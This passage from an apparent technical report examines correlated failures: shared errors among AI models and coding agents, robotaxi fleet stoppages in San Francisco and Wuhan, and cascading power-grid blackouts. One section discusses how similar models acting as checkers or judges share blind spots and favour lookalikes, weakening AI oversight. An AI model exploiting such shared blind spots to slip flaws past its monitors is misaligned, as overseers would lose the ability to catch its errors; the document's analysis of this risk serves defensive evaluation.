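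The formula describes programs that come from one population. Engineers can instead use two methods with different weaknesses. If A and B are the two methods, the chance of joint failure becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

and the covariance can be negative. A pair of methods does better than independence predicts if the inputs that defeat one tend to be easy for the other. Aircraft designers pursue this when they fit instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles.

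### Shared errors among AI models

Learned models can resemble each other because of overlapping training data, common base models, similar training procedures and shared software tools (Ghanem, 2026, *Builder, Defender, Breaker*). Competing companies may train on much of the same public text and code, so buying from different vendors is weak evidence that their models will fail independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on a million inputs. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed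 independently. Among the 13 programs in Pascal, the language the students had used, the count was 419, when fewer than 3 would be expected.

Most of these failures came from the same geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Using a different agent did not reliably remove the mistake. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents that Ron and colleagues could compare, 87 had both programs fail on exactly the same inputs.

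*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems and twelve models. Taking the majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, the share fell to 24%. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This is discouraging for infrastructure, because operators need redundancy most under extreme conditions.

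Models that answer questions also often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern among 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated connection. Shared errors are especially harmful to voting, because a wrong answer that several models choose can win.

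A voting scheme cannot produce the right answer if none of the models gives it. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on the more than 12,000 questions in the MMLU-Pro test and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of them, all 37 picked the same wrong option out of nine. Unanimity like this can also mean that the answer key is wrong.

Newer models make fewer errors, but researchers disagree about whether the remaining errors overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. So did Goel and colleagues in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. According to Ghanem, Goel and colleagues also found that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. In code, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models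 failed in more distinctive ways.

Each result could partly reflect how the researchers measured overlap. If an answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will agree on the correct answer and a study will count this as a shared error. The score that Nogueira and colleagues used stays low when one program fails many more tests than the other. On a problem with ten tests, two programs that both fail only the same test score 3. If a strong program fails one test and a weak one fails five, including that one, they score only 1, even though the weak program would not have caught the strong one's error. Strong models may therefore look more distinctive than they are. The evidence for rising similarity is somewhat better because it covers far more models, but neither *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* nor the study of code included the leading models of late 2026.

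Nearly all of these measurements concern language models, whereas grid forecasting models may share errors for simpler reasons. Two load forecasting models from different vendors may use temperature data from the same weather service. If that service misses a cold front, both forecasts will be too low, and operators who compare them will be reassured because they agree. Similar models can also lead many traders to sell at the same moment, and an attack built for one model often works on others like it.

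### What diversity still buys

In the two experiments with the interceptor program, voting helped, but it would have helped more if failures had been independent. The table gives average failures per million inputs, and its last column is calculated from the failure rates of the individual programs.

| Experiment | One program | Majority of three | Majority of three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
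| Knight and Leveson, students | 700 | 40 | 1 |
| Ron and colleagues, AI agents | 387 | 131 | 0.3 |

One AI program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for much of the improvement from voting. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, not far above the 131 for majorities of three. Voting therefore mainly protected against picking a very bad program, since even the worst group of three failed on only 419 inputs. It could not correct the circle mistake, because two programs that make it outvote a third that does not.

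Using diverse programs can still be worthwhile as insurance, because nobody knows in advance which program is the bad one. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, although their certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams independent would have meant restricting communication between its software and system engineers, which it relied on to catch errors in the requirements. When Littlewood and colleagues reviewed the record in 2001, they knew of no catastrophic failure traced to software design faults in a system with diverse software, but they could not say how much diversity had contributed to that record.

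Diversity helps more when the second component works in a different way. A conventional program that checks code for memory errors shares no training data with the model that wrote the code, so it will catch these errors even when they look natural to a language model. Its coverage is limited to properties that somebody has specified.

When the author and the checker are both learned models, Ghanem proposes measuring their independence directly. An engineer plants flaws from an unrelated source and measures what share the checker misses, then does the same with flaws that the author model produced. If the checker misses 10% of the planted flaws and 30% of the author model's, the pair lets through three times as many flaws as it would if the two models failed independently. An update to either model can change this ratio, so the engineer has to measure it again after each update.

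### Fleets of identical copies

Many operators have no diversity because they run one model on every unit. Suppose two fleets, like the car fleets described earlier, each have 1,000 units, and each unit fails on 0.1% of days. The units fail separately in the independent fleet and all together in the synchronised one.

Over 100 days, the independent fleet will have about 100 failures. The synchronised fleet has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of having none. The synchronised fleet will therefore usually have the better record, even though it can fail all at once.

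An assessor might treat the synchronised fleet's clean record as 100,000 separate unit-days. The zero-failure bound of 3/n would then give 95% confidence that a unit fails on at most 0.003% of days, when the true rate is 33 times higher. Since the units always behave alike, the record contains only 100 independent observations, and the correct bound is 3% regardless of fleet size.

Real fleets fall between these extremes. If r is the correlation between any two of m units on the same day, and different days are independent, then n unit-days are worth roughly

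n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent observations for estimating the average failure rate. With 1,000 units and a correlation of only 0.01, 100,000 unit-days are worth about 9,100. With a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about 990.

Small differences between copies can keep them from failing together. Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. This arrangement survived 82% of software failures in the operating records that Littlewood and colleagues cite, because many faults appear only in one exact internal state. Running copies out of step offers much less protection when the trigger reaches every copy, as a faulty update does. A robotaxi fleet can stop all at once when such a trigger reaches every car.

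The CrowdStrike outage showed how far such a failure can reach. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that runs deep inside Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and emergency call centres lost systems within the same few hours. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Backup computers that had installed the same update could not take over.

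CrowdStrike later traced the crash to a mismatch that had been present for months. One part of the software expected 21 values, but another supplied only 20. Earlier updates accepted anything in the 21st position, so the mismatch did no harm in testing or in use. The July update was the first to check that position, and computers crashed when they tried to read the missing value. Millions of machines had run without trouble until then because none had received an input that triggered the fault. CrowdStrike also sent the update to all its customers at once. A trial on a small group would probably have exposed the fault. Although this was an ordinary programming error, companies can also send a new version of a learned model to all their customers at once.

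In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, the Associated Press reported outages at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency between November 11 and 17, 2026. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI.

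Each shared service was still a common cause of failure for the people who depended on it. The fault at the aviation agency grounded flights across the country, regardless of how well each airline's own computers were working. The rush to fix security flaws found by AI may be a wider common condition, since hurried patches can break systems. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the National Security Agency's outage, though not for the others. If operators hold back a patch for testing, a known flaw stays open to attackers, but if they install a bad patch everywhere at once, it can take down the main system and its backup together.

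## Transport: how a robotaxi fleet stops all at once

A company's robotaxis run the same software and rely on the same support: mobile networks, data centres and a small group of staff who help when a car cannot work out how to proceed. If that support fails or falls behind, hundreds of cars can stop on the same evening, even if each one is working as designed. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025, and something similar probably happened in Wuhan three months later.

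### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire damaged a San Francisco substation owned by the utility PG&E. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later at around 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Nearly a third of the city lost power, and many traffic signals went dark.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. Sometimes the car first sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and it stays where it is until the answer arrives. The assistant only sends advice and does not take over the driving, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* explained.

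Waymo (2026) described the outage in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. For the first few hours, its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling some of them back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal and staff took longer to answer them. Some cars sat at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

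Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, described an earlier start, telling a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began almost immediately. The Voice of San Francisco reported that her department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take the cars off the streets.

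Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that Waymo logged as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, counted at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car. It also reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car, and some cars stopped more than once.

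At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA. One was the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Yet the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Both facts can be true because a count of crossings leaves out delay. A car that waited half an hour at a junction and then drove safely through it could count as both a stop and a crossing. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, which Waymo says they did not, more than three-quarters of the crossings could have happened without a long wait. The delayed crossings could still jam a city if they came close together on busy streets.

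If none of the crossings ended in a crash, the zero-failure bound would put the crash rate below about 1 in 2,300 crossings, which looks good as a reliability result. But that bound applies to one car at one junction, and the trouble that evening came from many cars needing help at the same time.

### The remote-assistance queue

Waymo has not published how many requests its staff can answer in a minute or how many arrived that evening, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose staff can answer 10 requests a minute. On a normal evening 2 arrive each minute, and staff answer them promptly. In a blackout 30 arrive each minute, and after t minutes the number of cars waiting is

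(30 − 10) × t = 20t.

After 30 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one in line will wait an hour. Even if demand returned to normal at that moment, staff would need another 75 minutes to clear the queue, because it would shrink by only 8 cars a minute.

Queues like this can form suddenly. A standard model assumes that requests arrive at random and treats the staff as one fast server. In this model, the average time to an answer is 1/(10 − a) minutes, where a is the number of requests per minute. That is 7.5 seconds when a is 2, one minute when a is 9, and ten minutes when a is 9.9. Above 10, the queue keeps growing for as long as demand stays that high. This sudden rise may explain why the cars coped with the blackout for several hours before the delays began.

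The example so far assumes a constant rate of new requests, but in a real fleet the rate falls as cars get stuck, because a waiting car does not send new requests. Suppose each moving car needs help once every 20 minutes on average. Ten answers a minute can then keep at most 200 cars moving, however large the fleet is. A fleet of 600 would start by sending 30 requests a minute and end up with about 400 cars waiting, for around 40 minutes each.

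Testing one of these cars would not reveal the problem. An engineer could repeat the test 3,000 times, and each time the car would send a request at the dark signal, get an answer within seconds and cross. A trial of 150 cars in a real blackout would also go well, since they would send 7.5 requests a minute and wait less than half a minute on average. The backlog appears only when the fleet grows beyond 200 cars, even if the cars' software stays the same.

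Waymo gave a similar explanation, saying that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to its current scale. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". At the March hearing, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars.

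A badly managed queue of requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant clears a car stuck behind another, that car still cannot move until somebody deals with the one in front. A system that handles requests in order of arrival could waste many answers on blocked cars.

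Smith said he was speculating about the cause. He also suggested that the blackout might have cut the mobile connection, or that the cars' software might have rejected the assistants' advice. Experts who spoke to Axios in the first days also suspected lost mobile service. Waymo's later account points to overload instead. The timing of the delays fits that account, but the evidence comes mainly from the company.

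To limit the queue, Waymo then set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and added a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In the illustrative example, if an alert prompted action after five minutes, there would be 100 cars in the queue at that point instead of 600. Cutting requests by three-quarters would reduce them to 7.5 a minute, which the existing staff could handle.

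The drawback of the second change is that more cars will cross dark junctions without a person checking first. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the software can manage this, but weaker evidence than they seem, because a person confirmed an unknown number of them.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On March 31, 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police reported no injuries, gave a "system failure" as the preliminary cause and said they were still investigating.

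Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributed the best-known figure, at least 100 cars, to a traffic officer in a video published by the news outlet The Paper, not to the police statement. The officer also said that passengers could open the doors but that some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some people spent nearly two hours in the cars.

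Baidu confirmed very little. Apollo Go's customer service acknowledged the next day that the company had suspended all its robotaxis in Wuhan. In April, a city transport official said the authorities would publish their findings. Service returned to a few outlying districts in August, but Apollo Go had still not published the cause or its fixes by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

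Press accounts give more detail than the police or Baidu confirmed. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days after the event, put the number of cars at 80 to 100. It stated as fact, without giving a source, that the cars had stopped in their lanes because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers. It also reported several rear-end collisions.

Some evidence from that night supports this account. An automated message in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, and a customer service agent told another passenger the same thing. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown was the more likely cause.

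The cars almost certainly stopped for a shared reason, but not necessarily a network fault. A faulty server or a bad software update could look the same to a passenger, and a customer service agent may know little more than the passenger does. TechNode (2026) reported that analysts were considering a flaw in the system's algorithms as well as a communication fault.

If the cars in Wuhan did lose their connection, the remedies from San Francisco would have been of little use, because additional remote staff could not have reached the cars. Each car would have needed to get out of traffic using only its own sensors and computers, which a draft Chinese standard would require when communications fail.

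Passengers in Wuhan also had trouble getting help. One pressed the emergency button repeatedly, but the system ended each call, and he reached customer service only after dialling more than 20 times, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A hotline that can handle one broken-down car at a time may be useless when a hundred stop together, much as Waymo's was for San Francisco's dispatchers.

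Beijing suspended new robotaxi permits for several months, but Baidu kept describing Apollo Go as very safe. In its first-quarter results, Baidu (2026) referred to "an outstanding safety record". In November its chief executive, Robin Li, said the service was about ten times as safe as human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Even if that is right about crashes, a crash rate doesn't include the harm done by cars that stop and block a road.

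### Why a safe stop can be unsafe for a city

When an automated car cannot finish its trip, engineers want it to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state in which a crash is unlikely. This is usually a sensible fallback for a single car, because other drivers can go around it and the company can quickly send somebody to move it.

Many cars stopping at once can do much more harm than the same number of breakdowns spread over different days. Suppose an ambulance must pass through 20 junctions, each blocked independently of the others. If 1 junction in 1,000 is blocked, the ambulance has a 98% chance of finding all 20 clear. If 1 in 20 is blocked, the chance drops to 36%. The ambulance could take another route, but that route may be blocked too, and the crews who retrieve stopped cars have to get through the same streets.

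Smith traces part of the problem to treating each automated car as independent instead of as part of a larger system. A car's software can stop the car because that is safest for that car, without accounting for 50 others nearby that are about to do the same. Remote assistance has the same weakness if staff handle each request in isolation. To clear a jam, someone may have to move particular cars first, such as one at the front of a line or one blocking a fire engine, even if other cars have waited longer.

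Smith also wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum level of safety that the stopped car must achieve, so that a company can't count every stop as a successful fallback. On the widely used scale published by the engineering society SAE, a level 4 car handles its own fallback, whereas a level 3 car depends on a person to take over. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

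The cars should not have kept going whatever the conditions, because a car that pushes through a crowded junction could kill someone, which would be worse than a traffic jam. Where there is room, a better fallback would be to leave the traffic lane before stopping, and Waymo eventually directed its fleet to pull over. Robotaxis were only part of the problem that evening. Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the number of failed signals, and the blackout also disrupted the city's trains.

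Safety was also part of Waymo's reason for suspending service so late. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, told the March hearing that the company did not immediately cancel trips because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The company also said PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Waiting may have been reasonable for each passenger, but it left more cars on the road when the requests surged.

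Cooper accepted that Waymo had communicated badly with the city. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that he promised to keep a line to city officials open throughout large events. The company also gave its hotline staff more training and began ranking problems by urgency, which could help with cars that block one another. However, it would not tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more staff for emergencies. In its January filing, it had told the state regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for new rules to address.

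### San Francisco in July and November 2026

On July 4, 2026, crowds gathered around the Golden Gate Bridge to watch fireworks. Dozens of Waymo cars then got stuck in the nearby Presidio, and some sat so long that they needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo attributed the disruption to extreme congestion and said it had affected "several" vehicles.

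Many people in the area also lost mobile phone service. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that a few dozen assistants could not free 100 stuck cars at once even if every car had a connection. Nobody has established how much either problem contributed that night. The bridge closure and the crowds would have caused long delays for any driver.

The floods of November 18 made it harder to judge whether the cars should stop. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that at about 10:20 a.m. a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere had spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times. The passenger could no longer reach support and suspected that too many people were calling at once. But stopping at deep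 water is sensible. Firefighters rescued two people from cars in another part of the city that morning.

This time Waymo acted sooner. It tracked the storm, reduced its fleet beforehand, and paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Five days later, it stopped all service in San Francisco from 4 a.m., before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

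| Event | What cars met | When Waymo suspended service |
|---|---|---|
| December 20, 2025 | Dark signals | Nearly five hours after the outage began |
| November 18, 2026 | Flooded streets | About 40 minutes after the car stopped on Oak Street |
| November 23, 2026 | Forecast storms | Before the storms arrived |

Waymo has therefore become quicker to take its cars off the road. There is much less evidence that the cars or their support staff cope better when the cars stay in service. In July and on November 18, cars again blocked streets, and at least one passenger again could not reach support. Neither event was a blackout, so neither tested the changes Waymo made for dark traffic signals. Without counts of stops like those from December, nobody outside the company can tell whether the later problems were smaller relative to the number of cars in service.

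Suspending service early also works only with some warning. Forecasters can predict a storm, but an earthquake could cut the power, the mobile network and several roads within a minute, while hundreds of cars are carrying passengers. Withdrawing the fleet will do more harm as people come to depend on it, since some may need a robotaxi to leave a dangerous area. Smith and Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, have urged companies and regulators to plan for this dependence, lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff.

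## Power grids: how local errors become blackouts

A stopped robotaxi delays the cars behind it, but their drivers can often find another route. When a power grid loses one component, the current in many others changes almost instantly. If those components have enough spare capacity, customers may notice nothing. Otherwise, more equipment disconnects, and a fault on one line can black out a region.

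### How a cascade spreads

Most cascades begin with something ordinary, such as a tree touching a power line. Relays, devices that monitor current and voltage, detect the fault and "trip" the line, meaning they open circuit breakers to take it out of service. Generators are still producing power and customers are still using it, so the flow shifts to the remaining lines. The laws of physics determine how much each line receives, whether or not it has spare capacity.

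Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 60 MW each to a city. If one trips, the other two carry 90 MW each and the city keeps its supply. If a second trips before operators can react, the last line has to carry all 180 MW. It overheats and sags until it touches something or its relay trips it, and the city loses power.

Voltage changes can also spread a failure. Voltage falls on heavily loaded lines and can rise on lightly loaded ones. Generators and some large customers disconnect when it moves too far from normal, to protect their equipment. Each disconnection changes the voltage nearby, sometimes in the direction that causes more disconnections.

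### The N-1 criterion

The main defence against cascades is the N-1 criterion, the rule that a grid must keep working after the loss of any single major element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. The three lines in the example meet it. After a loss, operators have limited time, typically about 30 minutes in North America, to rearrange the grid so that it could survive another loss.

Operators can only apply the rule to the grid as they understand it. If demand in the example is 20% higher than forecast, each line carries 72 MW. Losing one line then puts 108 MW on each of the other two, and both overload. The forecast error has removed the protection, but nothing goes wrong until a line trips. An attacker could remove the protection in the same way by tampering with demand data.

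The criterion also leaves out most combinations of losses. Planners study some likely pairs, such as two lines on the same towers, but a large grid has too many pairs to examine each one in detail. Relays can also disconnect healthy equipment, which turns one loss into several. The criterion does not account for probability either, so it treats a loss that happens every month the same as one that happens once a century.

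### The blackouts of 2003 and 2025

On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint U.S.-Canadian government task force traced the blackout to Ohio, where the alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy had failed shortly after 2 p.m. without the operators noticing. At 3:05 p.m. a high-voltage line sagged into a tree and tripped, although it was carrying less than half its rated load. Two more lines had tripped by 3:41. The operators did not know they needed to act, and the regional coordinator could not warn them in time because its software for estimating the state of the grid was not working properly either.

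Smaller lines then overloaded one after another. Just before 4:06 p.m., a relay treated heavy current and low voltage as a short circuit and tripped another major line. Within about seven minutes the failure had spread as far as New York and Ontario, and more than 500 generating units had shut down. Operators had almost no chance to intervene in those last minutes, though they could have done so during the first hour.

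The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025 developed even faster. All of continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m., after a cascade that lasted about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, and restoring supply in Spain took 16 hours.

A panel of 49 experts published the official final report on the blackout in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from the association of European grid operators, lists several interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected or quickly cut their output. As generators disconnected, the voltage rose, which caused more of them to disconnect. The panel had never seen a cascade of this kind in continental Europe. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported that the blackout revived a dispute about Spain's reliance on renewable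 energy, though the government and some experts rejected the claim that renewables had left the grid vulnerable.

Machine learning caused neither blackout, but a cascade can spread in the same way whatever produced the first error. In 2003, conventional software left operators misinformed about the state of the grid, as a faulty learned model could. The Iberian blackout shows a limit of training data, since a model trained only on earlier European blackouts would have had no example like it.

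### A branching model of outages

Engineers can study how outages multiply without simulating every line. In a branching model, each outage causes a random number of further outages, with an average of λ. Each of those causes λ more on average, and so on. If λ is below 1, a single initial outage leads to an expected total of

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ).

The total is 2 when λ is 0.5 and 10 when λ is 0.9. When λ is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade may continue until no equipment is left to disconnect.

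Component tests help estimate how often initial outages happen, but λ, the average number of further outages each outage causes, depends on how much spare capacity the rest of the grid has at the time. If better equipment halves the number of initial outages while heavier loading raises λ from 0.5 to 0.9, the total number of outages still rises to two and a half times its previous level.

Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, fitted the model to 8,864 line outages that one North American utility had recorded over ten years. They treated outages less than an hour apart as one cascade, and divided each cascade into stages wherever more than a minute passed between outages. λ averaged 0.29, but it rose as cascades progressed, from 0.18 between the first and second stages to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 at the next three, before levelling off at about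 0.75.

The average λ of 0.29 gives a total of 1.4 outages for each initial one, which matches the data but understates how far long cascades spread. Most cascades stop in the early stages, so those stages dominate the average. Once a cascade reaches its fifth stage, each outage there leads to about four in total, including itself. Dobson and Carreras also calculated that reducing λ in the early stages does the most to prevent long cascades.

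The method groups outages by timing alone, so it can link outages that did not cause one another. The utility's cascades began about 17 hours apart on average. Even if they were evenly spread, unrelated outages would fall within the same hour often enough to explain roughly a quarter of those in the second stage. A storm can also bring down several lines separately. The measured λ therefore combines true propagation with common causes and coincidence. This matters less for estimating how many lines may be out at once than for deciding how to prevent simultaneous outages.

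A later study, *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018), found the same acceleration in 14 years of outage data. It grouped outages close together in time into generations and counted the generations in each cascade. The probability that a cascade has exactly k generations is proportional to 1/k^s, where s is about 3. By this formula, 17% of cascades get past the first generation, but 82% of those that reach the tenth continue to an eleventh.

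About 0.5% of cascades in that study had ten or more generations. If λ had stayed constant at 0.29, fewer than 1 in 50,000 would have lasted that long. During storms, 3.7% of cascades did, about nine times the proportion in other conditions. A test record from mostly calm weather would therefore greatly underestimate the danger of long cascades in a storm.

### Why average blackout size is misleading

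Blackout sizes have what statisticians call a heavy tail, which means that very large blackouts are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. For large blackouts, the chance that the size S exceeds x is roughly

P(S > x) = C · x^(−α),

where C is a constant and α measures how quickly blackouts become rarer as they get larger. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, examined 22 years of records from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. They estimated α at close to 1 for the western grid, measured by the amount of demand cut off.

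When α is 1, a blackout ten times as large is only ten times as rare. If cost rises in proportion to size, blackouts between 1,000 and 10,000 MW contribute as much to expected cost as those between 100 and 1,000 MW. Cost may rise faster, since a long regional blackout can also stop water, transport and communications. Carreras and colleagues found that in the western grid, blackouts above 1,000 MW carried more total risk than medium-sized ones, and advised against using average blackout size.

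The problem with averages is even clearer in local networks. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, studied outage costs at five American utilities. At four of them α was 1 or less, which implies an infinite mean if the tail has no upper limit. Real costs do have a limit, which Ahmad and Dobson set at the cost of a month-long blackout of every customer. Even with this limit, the standard error at those four utilities was larger than the mean under the more pessimistic of their two extrapolations.

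Those four utilities would need at least 100 times as many events to estimate the mean cost as precisely as they can estimate the average logarithm of the cost. For a utility with 11 years of records, that means more than a thousand years of data. Ahmad and Dobson recommend using the average logarithm instead. They also suggest reporting how often costs exceed a high threshold and how steeply the tail of the cost distribution falls, both of which a utility can estimate from the data it has.

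*Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) points out that a single event can dominate even a total over many years. Utilities often leave out "major event days" to keep their reliability figures comparable from year to year. This is reasonable for tracking routine maintenance, but it removes the days that matter most for judging the risk of a large blackout.

Researchers disagree about why the distribution of blackout sizes has such a heavy tail. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts*, argued that the pattern fits a grid that operates near a critical point. On this view, growing demand uses up spare capacity until a blackout prompts upgrades, and the cycle repeats. Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, questioned this explanation because the times between blackouts did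 not follow the expected pattern and the number of blackouts varied by season. Carreras and colleagues replied in 2016 that the times between blackouts fit random triggers whose frequency slowly changes, and that the timing of triggers cannot be used to determine how the grid responds to them.

The heavy tail exists however that dispute is resolved, and it casts doubt on descriptions of large blackouts as freak events. According to Maturana and Blackburn, the Iberian report blamed a "perfect storm of multiple factors". That combination may well have been unprecedented, but with a heavy tail we should expect a very large blackout from time to time.

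Carreras and colleagues warned that some measures that prevent small blackouts can make large ones more likely. Better forecasts could have this effect if operators respond by keeping less capacity in reserve. The grid would then cost less to run on ordinary days but be less able to cope when a forecast is badly wrong.

### Interdependent networks

Power stations and substations rely on communications, and communications equipment needs electricity. Motivated by the Italian blackout of September 2003, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) modelled this dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. They paired every node in one network with a node in another. A node fails if its partner fails or if it is cut off from the main part of its own network, so a failure in one network can cause more in the other.

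For two randomly wired networks, let k be the average number of links per node and p the share of nodes that survive the initial damage. The share still working at the end, P, satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

The term in brackets is the chance that a node stays connected to the main part of its network. It is squared because both partners must stay connected. The equation for a single network is the same but without the square.

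If k is 4, a single network shrinks gradually and falls apart only when the initial damage reaches 75% of its nodes, while the paired networks collapse at about 39%. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from 31% to almost none. An engineer who tested the paired networks with gradually increasing damage would see little sign that collapse was close.

Real grids differ from this model. Many substations have batteries and can run for a time without communications, and engineers do not wire networks at random. The model also spreads failure through direct links, whereas in a real grid power can shift to lines far away. According to *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015), the next line to fail may be far from the last, both geographically and within the network. The 39% threshold is therefore no guide to any actual grid. The model is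 more useful for showing that dependence between networks can turn a gradual decline into a sudden collapse.

Thapa and colleagues note that shared models, data and automated tools can spread a failure between systems that have no direct physical connection. If two neighbouring operators use the same forecasting model, for example, an error in it could leave both short of power on the same evening, when each was counting on help from the other.

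### Learned screening, forecasting and control

A grid with 5,000 elements has about 12.5 million possible pairs of outages (5,000 × 4,999 / 2). Suppose 100 of those pairs would start a cascade. A model that labels every pair safe is 99.999% accurate but useless, because it misses all 100.

Now suppose a better model catches 95 of the dangerous pairs and also flags 0.1% of the safe ones by mistake. If a full simulation takes one second per pair, the two models compare as follows:

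| | Calls every pair safe | Learned screening model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pairs caught | 0 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Safe pairs flagged | 0 | About 12,500 |
| Accuracy | 99.999% | 99.9% |
| Time to simulate flagged pairs | None | 3.5 hours |

Simulating all the pairs would take about 145 days on the same computer. The second model is less accurate but far more useful. Engineers should therefore judge a screening model by its recall (the share of dangerous pairs it catches) and the number of false alarms it raises.

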